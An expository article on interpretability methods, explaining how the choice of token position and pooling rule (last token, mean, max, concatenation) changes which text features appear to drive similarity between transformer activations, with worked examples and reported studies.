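# How the choice of token position and pooling affects which features appear to drive similarity between transformer activations

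## What is compared when two transformer activations are called similar?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, turns each text into a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, called activations. Texts with similar activations have something in common in the model's computation, and much research tries to identify which features of the texts they share, such as topic, syntax, wording, language or style. A feature drives similarity to the extent that texts sharing it have more similar activations than texts that do not, other things being equal. Because a transformer produces one activation for each word or word fragment, rather than one for the whole text, researchers must first decide which activations to use and how to combine them. That decision can change which feature seems to drive the similarity.

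### From a text to a table of activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each one, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the activation of the token at position $t$ after layer $l$ as

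$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + f_t^{l}$$

Here $a_t^l$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $f_t^l$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each layer only adds to the existing activation, so the activation after any layer equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that its axes have no special status, because rotating the whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

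Attention determines how much of the text an activation can reflect. Most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token from the ones so far. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes attention at position $t$ in a decoder as a weighted sum only over positions up to $t$. This restriction is called the causal mask. An encoder such as BERT, an older Google model for analysing text, has no such mask, so each of its activations can draw on the entire text.

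Two short sentences show what follows from this:

- A: The dog chased the cat
- B: The cat was chased by the dog

This example assumes that each word is one token and that the model adds no extra token at the start, though many models do. Counting from 0, sentence A occupies positions 0 to 4 and sentence B positions 0 to 6. The two describe the same event with mostly the same words, but they differ in syntax and end on different nouns. In a decoder, the activation of "dog" reflects two words in A and the full sentence in B. The activation of the opening "The" reflects only that token, so it is identical in A and B at every layer, and would be identical in any other text that began with the same token. In an encoder, every activation reflects the full sentence, including that of the opening "The". Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) conclude in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated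 Tokens)* that an encoder's tokens are comparable with one another because they are computed under shared context, whereas averaging over a decoder's tokens mixes vectors computed under unequal context.

Stacking all the activations of one text gives a table with three axes, which Wang and colleagues write as $H \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times T \times D}$ for $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and $D$ dimensions. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a common size, sentence A produces 32 × 5 × 4,096 numbers, about 655,000, and sentence B about 918,000. Choosing a layer removes one axis and leaves a 5 × 4,096 table for A and a 7 × 4,096 table for B. No standard formula for the similarity of two vectors applies to two tables of different shapes, so the token axis must also be removed before such a formula can be used.

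### Pooling, concatenation and per-position comparison

Pooling is any rule that turns a text's token activations into one vector. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the usual rules. The table below adapts these and adds alternatives that keep the token activations separate. In the table, $h_t$ is a token's activation at the chosen layer, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations for sentences A and B, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

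| Rule | Formula | What it compares in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token pooling | $h_{T-1}$ | "cat" with "dog" |
| Mean pooling | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h_t$ | the average of five activations with the average of seven |
| Max pooling | $\max_t h_{t,d}$ for each dimension $d$ | the highest value in each dimension, whichever token supplies it |
| Concatenation of the last $k$ tokens | $[h_{T-k};\,\dots;\,h_{T-1}]$ | with $k=5$, "The dog chased the cat" with "was chased by the dog", in order |
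| Per-position, by index | $\cos(a_t, b_t)$ for each shared $t$ | "The" with "The", "dog" with "cat", "chased" with "was", and so on |
| Per-position, by word | $\cos(a_i, b_j)$ where $i$ and $j$ hold the same word | "dog" with "dog", "cat" with "cat" |
| Per-position, by best match | $\frac{1}{T_A}\sum_i \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$ | each word of A with the nearest word of B |

Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activation. In a decoder, that token has had access to the rest of the text, which is why *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) says that its activation can serve as a summary. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, and the same paper notes that this dilutes a signal active in only a few tokens. Even with equal weights, a token with a very long vector, such as an attention sink (a token, usually the first, that draws much of the attention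 whatever the text says), can outweigh all the others in the sum. Ennadir and colleagues list sum pooling as a separate rule. It omits the division by the number of tokens, $T$, which changes the length of the result but not its direction, so the cosine between two texts is the same as with mean pooling.

Max pooling preserves a signal that is strong in a single token, but is more sensitive to outliers. It can take dimension 1 from "dog" and dimension 2 from "chased", so the result may not resemble any token's activation. Concatenation keeps token order but produces long vectors, with 20,480 dimensions for five tokens in the example. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, found it feasible only for sentences of moderate length. Concatenation also requires the same number of tokens $k$ from both texts, which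 cuts "The cat" from sentence B in the example.

Per-position comparison produces several scores unless the researcher averages them. Each way of matching positions has a drawback. Matching by index compares "cat" with "by" at position 4 because the passive has a different word order. Matching by word leaves "was" and "by" without partners and needs a further rule for "the", which occurs twice in each sentence. Best match gives every word a partner, but the average over A's words will generally differ from the average over B's.

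Researchers often choose a token position or pooling rule by habit. Agarwal (2026), who benchmarks 19 pooling rules in *PoolBench*, observes that studies of steering typically use one rule and test no others. Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. Part of the habit comes from BERT, whose users take the activation of a special classification token trained to represent the whole input. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) traces its own use of the last token to that practice, although ordinary decoders have no token trained this way. The usual one-line justification, given in *Follow the Features* (2026), is that only the last token attends to every token in the sequence under the causal mask. This is true, but the last token's activation may not retain what each earlier token contributed, and at the final layer it must also supply the next-token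 prediction. Conventions differ even between studies with similar aims. Of two groups that compared activations across models, Cheng and colleagues used the last token and Huh and colleagues used the average, according to Acevedo and colleagues. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the last token in all its main experiments and examines pooling in an appendix.

### Comparing two texts in one model

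Once each text has a single vector, the standard score is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is -1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, and rotating both vectors in the same way does not change it. This second property suits the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary in the sense Elhage and colleagues describe.

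A component that all texts share can raise the cosine similarity between any two of them. If two texts have activations (10, 1) and (10, -1), their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. But if every text in the collection has a value near 10 in the first dimension, the agreement there is not specific to this pair. Subtracting a shared mean of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), whose cosine is -1. A raw cosine of 0.98 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated texts would score. To see how a feature affects similarity, we need to compare the cosines of pairs that share the feature with those of pairs that do not.

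### Comparing two layers or models over many texts

Other researchers ask whether two layers, or two models, arrange the same texts in the same way. Cosine similarity between their vectors is little help here, because two models may have different numbers of dimensions. Even when the numbers match, there is no reason to expect dimension 12 in one model to correspond to dimension 12 in the other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by measuring the similarity of every pair of examples within each space, then comparing the two patterns of similarities. The result describes a whole collection of texts.

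Their measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two matrices with one row per text, in the same order, after subtracting from each column its mean. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the two arrangements match up to rotation, uniform scaling and a shift of the mean. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately did not let the measure ignore more than that. They prove that any index which ignores all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every full-rank matrix with at least as many dimensions as examples. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sentences, such an index could not tell a good match from a bad one.

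Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a general method of computing a table of pairwise similarities in each space, listing the entries below each table's diagonal, and correlating the two lists. A thousand texts give 499,500 pairs. The similarity measure used in the tables determines what RSA ignores. A mean shared by all texts affects the result with cosine similarity but not with Euclidean distance.

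Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each text's $k$ nearest neighbours in the two spaces. For each text, it divides the number of neighbours the two sets share by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets, then averages this ratio over all texts. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the score can be high even when the order of the neighbours is completely different.

CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap are symmetric: exchanging the two spaces leaves the score as it was. Information Imbalance, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced, has a direction. For each of $N$ texts, one finds its nearest neighbour in space X and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance in space Y. Then

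$$\Delta(X \to Y) \approx \frac{2}{N} \times (\text{average rank in } Y \text{ of the nearest neighbour in } X)$$

If nearest neighbours in X are also nearest neighbours in Y, the average rank is 1 and the score is close to 0. If X carries no information about Y, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the score is about 1. With 1,000 texts and an average rank of 50, the score is 0.1. *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021), which applies the measure to materials data, notes that using ranks instead of distances makes it insensitive to changes of scale.

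The direction of comparison matters when one space contains more information than the other. Acevedo and colleagues give the parabola $y = x^2$ as the simplest case, since $x$ determines $y$ but $y$ does not determine the sign of $x$. They also ran a controlled test with 2,500 random points in ten dimensions, deriving Y from X by a linear map plus noise. They raised the rank of the map step by step so that Y kept more of X. Information Imbalance was clearly lower from X to Y than from Y to X. CKA and neighbour overlap followed the overall strength of the relation, but because they are symmetric, they could not show which space contained more information.

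| Measure, in its usual form | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores rotation | Ignores a shared mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of two texts | yes | yes, if the same for both | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes |
| RSA with cosine tables | yes | yes | no |
| Neighbour overlap by cosine | yes | yes | no |
| Information Imbalance by Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes |

Measures for whole collections can also be used to study a feature within one model, if the researcher pairs texts that share that feature. Acevedo and colleagues passed sentences from novels and their translations through the language model DeepSeek-V3 and tested whether sentences with nearby activations in English also have nearby activations in Italian. The paired sentences share a meaning but are in different languages. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, Information Imbalance rose to 1 at every layer,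 so the predictability depended on matching each sentence with its own translation.

All of these collection measures need one row per text. In a survey covering neural networks in general, Klabunde and colleagues suggest flattening the activations when a network produces a table for each input, as image networks do. For a transformer, flattening means concatenating every token, so sentences A and B would give rows of 20,480 and 28,672 numbers, which do not fit into one matrix. Computing CKA therefore requires first pooling the tokens or cutting each text to a fixed number of them, as does taking the cosine of two sentences. CKA scores computed from last tokens and from means describe different matrices.

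## How do researchers measure which feature drives the similarity?

After choosing the tokens, the layer and the score, a researcher can compute the similarity between any two texts, but cannot tell from that number alone which feature of the texts is responsible for it. For example, two Python programs that add up the digits of a number share a task, a programming language and many words, any of which could make their activations similar. To separate these features, researchers compare pairs of texts that share different features, fit a regression to the similarities of many pairs, or calculate how much of the variation in the activations each feature explains.

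Four invented programs can illustrate all of these methods. Two add up the digits of a number and two multiply them, with one of each written in Python and the other in Java. The four programs form six pairs. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.9 for the two pairs that share only the function they compute, 0.6 for the two that share only the language, and 0.5 for the two that share neither.

### Matched pairs

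The simplest design turns the definition of driving similarity into a subtraction. For a feature $f$:

$$D_f = \overline{\cos}(\text{pairs sharing } f) - \overline{\cos}(\text{pairs not sharing } f)$$

The two groups of pairs should differ only in the feature being measured. In the example, the right baseline for both features is the pairs that share neither function nor language. Compared with those pairs, sharing a function raises the cosine by 0.4, and sharing a language raises it by 0.1. If a researcher instead compared the same-language pairs with all four remaining pairs, sharing a language would seem to lower the cosine by 0.1, because two of those four pairs share a function, which raises their average to 0.7.

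*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* applies this design to 688 short texts in 241 matched sets. Each set expresses one idea in up to three surface forms, such as code and pseudocode. The study compares the outputs of sparse autoencoders rather than raw activations. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of learned components, most of them zero. For GPT-2 Small, the mean cosine was about 0.5 for texts on the same topic in different forms and 0.14 for texts on different topics. For the larger Gemma 2 9B, the gap was only 0.13. The article gives Gemma's same-topic score as 0.825 in its summary table and 0.93 in its main text, but the gap is the same in both places.

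The smaller gap in Gemma does not show that topic matters less there, because unrelated texts already scored about 0.7 or 0.8, which left little room for a shared topic to raise the score. Another measure, how much closer each text lies to its own group than to other groups, was higher for topic than for surface form, by a wider margin in Gemma than in GPT-2. Differences in cosine are therefore easiest to interpret within one model and layer. The comparison also does not separate the effect of topic from that of any words shared by versions of the same idea.

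To check whether a gap in similarity could be due to chance, researchers often use a permutation test. They shuffle the topic labels among the texts, recompute the gap, and repeat this many times to see how often shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. Shuffling labels among texts is better than shuffling them among pairs, because each text belongs to many pairs and so the pairs are not independent. In both models, the topic gap had a p-value below 0.0001 on such a test.

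The same design works for sentences that share only syntax or only meaning, and for words with the same spelling but different meanings.

### Regression on the similarity of pairs

Perfectly matched pairs are often hard to find. A regression can use imperfect ones, because it estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others in the equation constant. For the four programs it would be

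$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = b_0 + b_1 \, s^{\text{function}}_{ij} + b_2 \, s^{\text{language}}_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if texts $i$ and $j$ share the feature and 0 if they do not, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the cosine that the equation does not explain. The invented cosines give $b_0 = 0.5$, $b_1 = 0.4$ and $b_2 = 0.1$, the same effects as the matched pairs. A regression can also include quantities that are not simply shared or unshared, such as how common a word is.

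Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used this approach on BERT in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. They took about 5,400 pairs of sentences in which the same word appears, sometimes in different forms such as "carry" and "carries". Experts had already judged whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For each pair, the researchers averaged the target word's activations over BERT's last four layers and calculated the cosine between the two averages. This compares activations at the word's position, without pooling over the rest of the sentence. They then ran separate regressions for pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings, so that meaning could not account for the effects of the other variables.

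| Variable | Effect on cosine, same meaning | Effect on cosine, different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of the word's frequency in BERT's training data | -0.010 | -0.013 |
| Each doubling of its number of dictionary senses | -0.002 (not significant) | -0.009 |
| Same word form in both sentences | +0.056 | +0.047 |
| Noun instead of verb | +0.008 | -0.006 (not significant) |
| Share of the variation in cosines explained ($R^2$) | 0.242 | 0.204 |

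These effects are large enough to change a conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues used the cosine to guess whether two uses of a word had the same meaning, the best threshold was 0.8. The regression can predict the cosine for a verb with four senses and about 16,000 occurrences in the training data. If two sentences use the verb with the same meaning, the predicted cosine is 0.81 when they contain the same form of the verb and 0.76 when they do not. The threshold would therefore misclassify the second pair as having different meanings.

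Frequency can matter even more than form. For pairs with the same meaning, a thousandfold increase in a word's frequency (about ten doublings) lowers the predicted cosine by roughly 0.1. Among the most frequent words, the experts judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, while the cosine threshold classified only 25% that way. Few people comparing two texts would think to control for word frequency. These coefficients apply only to BERT, a model from 2018, but the design can be used with any model.

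For pairs with the same meaning, adding word form to a regression on frequency and number of senses raised $R^2$ from 0.142 to 0.241. The larger regression still left more than three-quarters of the variation in cosines unexplained.

### Variance explained in the activations

A third approach works with the activations themselves, before anyone calculates a similarity. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activation vector of text $x$ after subtracting the mean over all texts, and let $f(x)$ be the value of a feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, find the linear map $W_f$ that best predicts the activations from the feature, and then calculate

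$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \phi(x_i) - W_f f(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}$$

For a feature with two values, the prediction is the mean activation of the texts that have the same value. $R_f^2$ is 1 if all texts with the same value have identical activations, and close to 0 if knowing the value does not help predict the activation. Lampinen and colleagues fit the map on one set of inputs and calculate $R_f^2$ on another, so the score can fall slightly below 0 when the prediction fails to generalize.

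The invented cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would arise from four activations of the form $(\sqrt{15}, \pm 2, \pm 1)$. The first value is the same for all the programs, the second depends on the function and the third on the language. Subtracting the mean removes the first value. The function then explains 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance and the language explains 20%, the same four-to-one ratio as the cosine effects of 0.4 and 0.1. Real data will not match so neatly, because the activations differ in length and the features are rarely balanced. In general, though, a feature that moves activations a long way has a large influence on the distances and angles between them.

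$R_f^2$ differs from the accuracy of a probe, a classifier trained to predict a feature from activations. A probe needs only one direction that reliably separates the feature's values, even if the activations vary little along it. It can therefore be perfectly accurate on a feature that explains 1% of the variance and barely affects any cosine similarity.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) uses variance explained to measure how much of the variation in activations comes from the function a program computes and how much from the language it is in. The researchers made this measurement at each layer of recent language models that write code. They had each model solve 20 programming tasks in each of ten languages, from Python to Haskell. For comparison, they included Pythia-6.9B, an older model without extensive training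 on code.

| Part of the network | Larger share in the coding models | Larger share in Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Language | Language |
| Middle layers | Function | Language |
| Late layers | Language | Language |

In Pythia's middle layers, function's influence on similarity also grows somewhat relative to language's, but it never becomes the larger of the two. A researcher who measures only one layer could therefore name either feature as the main driver of similarity in the same coding model, depending on the layer.

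The choice of tokens could also affect this profile, and Christensen and colleagues do not specify which ones they used. Their main experiments use a shared suffix, a formatting instruction that ends every prompt with identical tokens at identical positions. Any difference between two prompts' activations at those positions must have come from the earlier text through attention. If the profile instead uses the tokens of the programs, Python and Java also differ in the words and punctuation at each position, which would add to language's share. The rise and fall of the function's share is informative in either case, but it may overtake language's share at different layers for other tokens.

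### When features combine

Dividing the variance between function and language assumes that their effects add up. Sometimes they do not, and a particular combination has an effect of its own. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured this for words that belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They write the mean activation of word $i$ in class $c$ as

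$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha(i)$ is what the two uses of "walk" have in common, and $\beta(c)$ is what all the verbs share. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is what is particular to "walk" as a verb. The researchers used the activation of each word's last token, although nearly all the words were single tokens. They studied 78 words that occur as both noun and verb and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object, in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

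An average over 15 or 20 sentences still contains some noise from those particular sentences, and the noise would inflate the interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences of each word into two halves, estimated every component in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they cancel on average. At the final layer, the components had these shares across the six models:

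| Classes compared | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject and object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

The interaction was below 1% at the embedding layer, as expected, because the model has not yet used context to tell the noun from the verb.

The word's share is large in these percentages because they describe averages over many sentences, which remove most of the influence of context. When Houghton and colleagues instead measured shares of the variation among individual tokens, the word explained 19–38%, the class 1–3% and the interaction 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% was specific to the context. Word identity will therefore dominate a comparison of averaged activations but not of single occurrences, where context matters most. The researchers also divided each dimension by its standard deviation so that a few dimensions with extreme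 values would not dominate the results. Raw cosines give those dimensions much more weight, so they could produce a different ranking.

A small share can still contain much information. After the word component and the direction that all nouns or all verbs share were removed, a probe could still distinguish noun uses from verb uses of the same word with 90–94% accuracy in the largest models of the two families. With shuffled class labels, its accuracy was about 50%.

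### Does the model use the features that drive similarity?

A feature's effect on similarity does not necessarily show how important it is to the model's computation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this relationship by training networks on features whose importance they controlled. In their basic experiment, a small non-transformer network receives 32 binary inputs and is trained to output two features. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The features are independent, each determines one output, and the trained network gets both right every time on new data.

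In the last layer before the output, the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%, according to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. Yet the network used both features. When the researchers added a vector along the direction of the hard feature, they could flip the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the easy one. The hard feature needed a smaller vector than the easy one because the activations varied less along its direction.

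Part of the imbalance comes from learning order. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its share of the variance kept growing long after they had learned it. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated. A nonlinear feature can also take several forms inside a network. For example, there are different ways to compute whether a sum is odd. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs, not just by the final answer. With this broader measure and the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared. A feature's frequency also has an effect, as features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

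Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers with an encoder and a decoder to read a string of letters and output eight of its features one after another, in an order that varied between 128 data sets. In the decoder, they measured each feature at the position where the model was about to output it. Features that came earlier in the output generally explained more variance. In the encoder, where they concatenated the activations of all the input tokens, output order had little effect.

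A related experiment used English sentences generated from a grammar. Sentence structure explained the most variance in the encoder, but the identity of the nouns in particular roles explained the most in the decoder. Features with more possible answers tended to take up more variance near the output, and a noun can be any of many words, while its number can only be singular or plural. The encoder and decoder are different parts of the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token choice. Still, anyone who looked only at the positions where the model gives its answers would have missed that syntax dominated in the encoder.

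These imbalances also affect comparisons between networks. With RSA, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave much the same results.

One objection is that this imbalance is not a bias, because the easy and hard features require different computations and the difference in variance has real consequences, such as how large a perturbation it takes to change the network's answer. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues wrote that they sympathize with this view but are concerned with the conclusions people draw. Whatever the imbalance is called, common analyses will direct attention to some of the features a system uses and away from others. The objection seems right about what drives similarity. If the easy feature explains ten times as much variance as the hard one, it does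 drive the similarity, and a high similarity score is correct. But it is a mistake to treat the size of that effect as a measure of how much the model relies on the feature.

The easier feature does not always have the larger effect on similarity. The activations of some image networks varied more with an object's shape than with its color, although color was easier to learn. Certain combinations of training settings also reversed the usual pattern in the small networks. These experiments show that a feature's effect on similarity can differ from how much the network uses that feature. They cannot predict the size of this difference in a large model, because all the networks were far smaller than current language models and learned artificial tasks.

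To find out whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. Christensen and colleagues did this for operations such as squaring a result. They estimated how each operation changes the model's stored state, using other functions, programming languages and wordings, then applied that change to a new prompt. Depending on the model, this produced the correct modified program in 48 to 111 of 160 cases, while random changes never did. Such tests also depend on token position. In another model, Mistral-Small-3.2, similar edits at the shared suffix largely failed, which may only mean that this model keeps the information at other tokens. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to intervene on from the same similarity and variance analyses, so a successful intervention cannot rule out other features that those analyses missed.

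### Controls

All three designs need features that vary independently. If every French text in a collection is about law and every English one is about sport, no calculation can separate language from topic, and the $R^2$ for each would include the same variance. Lampinen and colleagues avoid this by generating data in which the features are statistically independent, while Christensen and colleagues pair every task with every language. Where complete independence is impossible, a researcher can include the unwanted feature in the regression. Lampinen and colleagues did this with length in a task on nested brackets, because longer strings tended to have different structures.

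Shuffling shows what score to expect when there is no real relationship. Acevedo and colleagues used it on their translated sentences. The shuffle should preserve everything except the link being tested. For example, Houghton and colleagues shuffled noun and verb labels only within each word, so each word had as many noun labels and as many verb labels as before.

An untrained model with random weights shows how much of an effect comes from the input and architecture rather than from learning. Some features are present in the activations before training. In the experiment with easy and hard features, a probe could read the easy one from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. An untrained transformer will also give somewhat similar activations to texts that share many words, since identical tokens start from identical embeddings. Architecture can also create apparent structure during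 training. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had purely additive effects. They still detected an interaction in 45% of the runs with a nonlinear network, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although it was typically below 1% of the total. An interaction of that size in a language model would therefore be weak evidence that the language itself contains one.

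## Why can the choice of pooling change the answer by itself?

Two researchers using the same model, layer, texts and controls can disagree about which feature drives similarity, without either making a mistake, if one compares last-token activations and the other compares averages over tokens. This is because pooling changes how much each feature contributes to a text's vector. A small invented model of activations shows how.

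### A two-part model

Suppose the activation of the token at position $t$ has two parts:

$$h_t = a\,u + b\,v_t$$

Here $u$ is a topic direction, which is the same at every token of the text, and $v_t$ is a local direction, which is different at every token and might represent the word there. $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the topic and local parts. All directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and two texts share a direction only if they share the corresponding feature. This is an illustration and does not describe any real network.

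For two texts that share only their topic, the dot product of the last tokens is $a^2$ and each last token has squared length $a^2 + b^2$, so

$$\cos_{\text{last}} = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

Averaging leaves the topic part at full strength, because every token contributes the same $a\,u$. The local parts point in $T$ different directions, and the average of $T$ perpendicular vectors of length $b$ has a length of only $b/\sqrt{T}$. The mean-pooled cosine is therefore

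$$\cos_{\text{mean}} = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2/T}$$

Now suppose that the texts have different topics but share the local part of their final token, for instance because they end on the same word. The last-token cosine is $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$. Each average contains only $1/T$ of that local part, so the mean-pooled cosine is $(b^2/T^2)/(a^2 + b^2/T)$. With $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and $T = 20$, the scores are:

| What the two texts share | Last token | Mean |
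|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Local part of the final token only | 0.90 | 0.016 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that share neither feature score 0, so a matched-pair comparison would find effects equal to these cosines. The final word matters nine times as much as the topic when we compare last tokens, but the topic matters about 44 times as much as the final word when we compare means of the same activations.

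The reversal occurs across a wide range of values. With last tokens, the topic has the larger effect only if $a > b$. With means, it does so whenever $a > b/T$. For $T = 20$, the two methods therefore give different answers whenever the local part is between 1 and 20 times as strong as the topic part, and longer texts widen that range.

### What averaging favours

The same reasoning applies to any feature with its own direction. If its strength at token $t$ is $c_t$, its strength in the mean is the average of the $c_t$. A feature with strength 1 at all twenty tokens keeps a strength of 1, while a feature with strength 1 at only one token drops to 0.05. The dot product multiplies the strengths in the two texts, so if the second feature averages 0.05 in both, it adds only 0.0025. It would have to be twenty times as strong in each text to match the first. A feature can also cancel out if its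 sign changes between tokens. For example, if a direction is positive at nouns and negative at verbs, a text with equal numbers of both can average to zero along it, even though the feature is at full strength at every token.

In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) did this kind of accounting on encoders trained to compare sentences. They decomposed each token's activation into a few directions from a learned set, then tracked how much each direction contributed to the mean. In the model they examined most closely, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation contributed far less. A direction associated with numerals, which appear at few tokens, had little influence. They also note that the mean cannot distinguish a feature that is moderately active throughout from one that occasionally spikes. Some directions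 contributed negatively and partly cancelled others, which can happen because the learned directions overlap, unlike the perpendicular ones in the two-part model.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, describe averaging as a low-pass filter, which keeps what changes slowly along a signal and removes what changes quickly. They split each activation in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, into the average over one conversation turn and a token-specific remainder. They then trained separate sparse autoencoders on averages and on single tokens. The autoencoder trained on averages reconstructed new averages with an error of 0.097, on a scale where outputting all zeros scores 1. Its error on single tokens was 1.8, worse than outputting zeros.

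In one example from Der and colleagues, a reply wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The autoencoder trained on averages had active components for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The one trained on single tokens had active components for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the error. They chose their examples to illustrate this contrast, so the examples do not show how often it occurs.

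*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compared pooling rules for detecting environmental, social and governance content in sentences. Max pooling, which does not dilute brief features, did best on the social and governance tasks, and the last token did best on the environmental one.

### What concatenation keeps

Concatenating all twenty tokens gives a third answer in the two-part model. Every token vector has the same length, so the cosine of the concatenated vectors equals the average of the twenty cosines between tokens at the same position. Sharing only a topic gives a cosine of 0.10, and sharing only the final token's local part gives 0.9/20, or 0.045, so the topic again contributes more, but only about twice as much.

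Concatenation also keeps the order of the tokens. Suppose two texts have the same topic and the same twenty local parts, rearranged so that none keeps its position. The cosine between their means is 1 because the means are identical, but the cosine between their concatenated vectors is only 0.10 because those vectors match only in topic.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports a real case in which keeping positions separate made a difference, although it compares layers rather than texts. Its method compresses a language model by merging layers, which it selects using similarity scores such as CKA. The paper measures the compressed model's performance by perplexity, an error score for predicting text.

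| Model | Share of variance across positions found in the top 5% of positions | Perplexity using means | Perplexity using all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16% | 35.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 26.7 | 36.8 |

The paper attributes the result to averaging, which removes the signal that Mistral concentrates in a few positions. Mistral's largest outlier was also more than eight times the size of the other two models', so a few extreme tokens may be responsible. In those two models, keeping every position gave a worse result than averaging.

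### Where the model fails

In the two-part model, a word has the same local part wherever it appears, so the mean is a bag of words, reflecting which words a text contains but not their order. This is accurate for static word vectors, which do not depend on context. For example, *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) notes that the static vectors for "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" have the same mean. Averaging also ignores the order of contextual activations, but reordering the words changes the activations themselves. In a decoder, "dog" at the start of a sentence has no earlier words to draw on, whereas "dog" at the end can draw on "human chased". *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that mean pooling of contextual activations cannot distinguish two passages that use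 the same function words, such as "the" and "of", in different orders.

The assumption that local parts are perpendicular is also unrealistic, because attention copies information between tokens and makes their activations overlap. Averaging removes only what differs between tokens. If the local parts within each text have a pairwise cosine of 0.3, the topic-only score for means falls from 0.69 to 0.25, while the last-token score stays at 0.10.

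In some models, the tokens of a text overlap so much that pooling matters little. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, compare how widely a text's tokens spread around their mean with the length of that mean:

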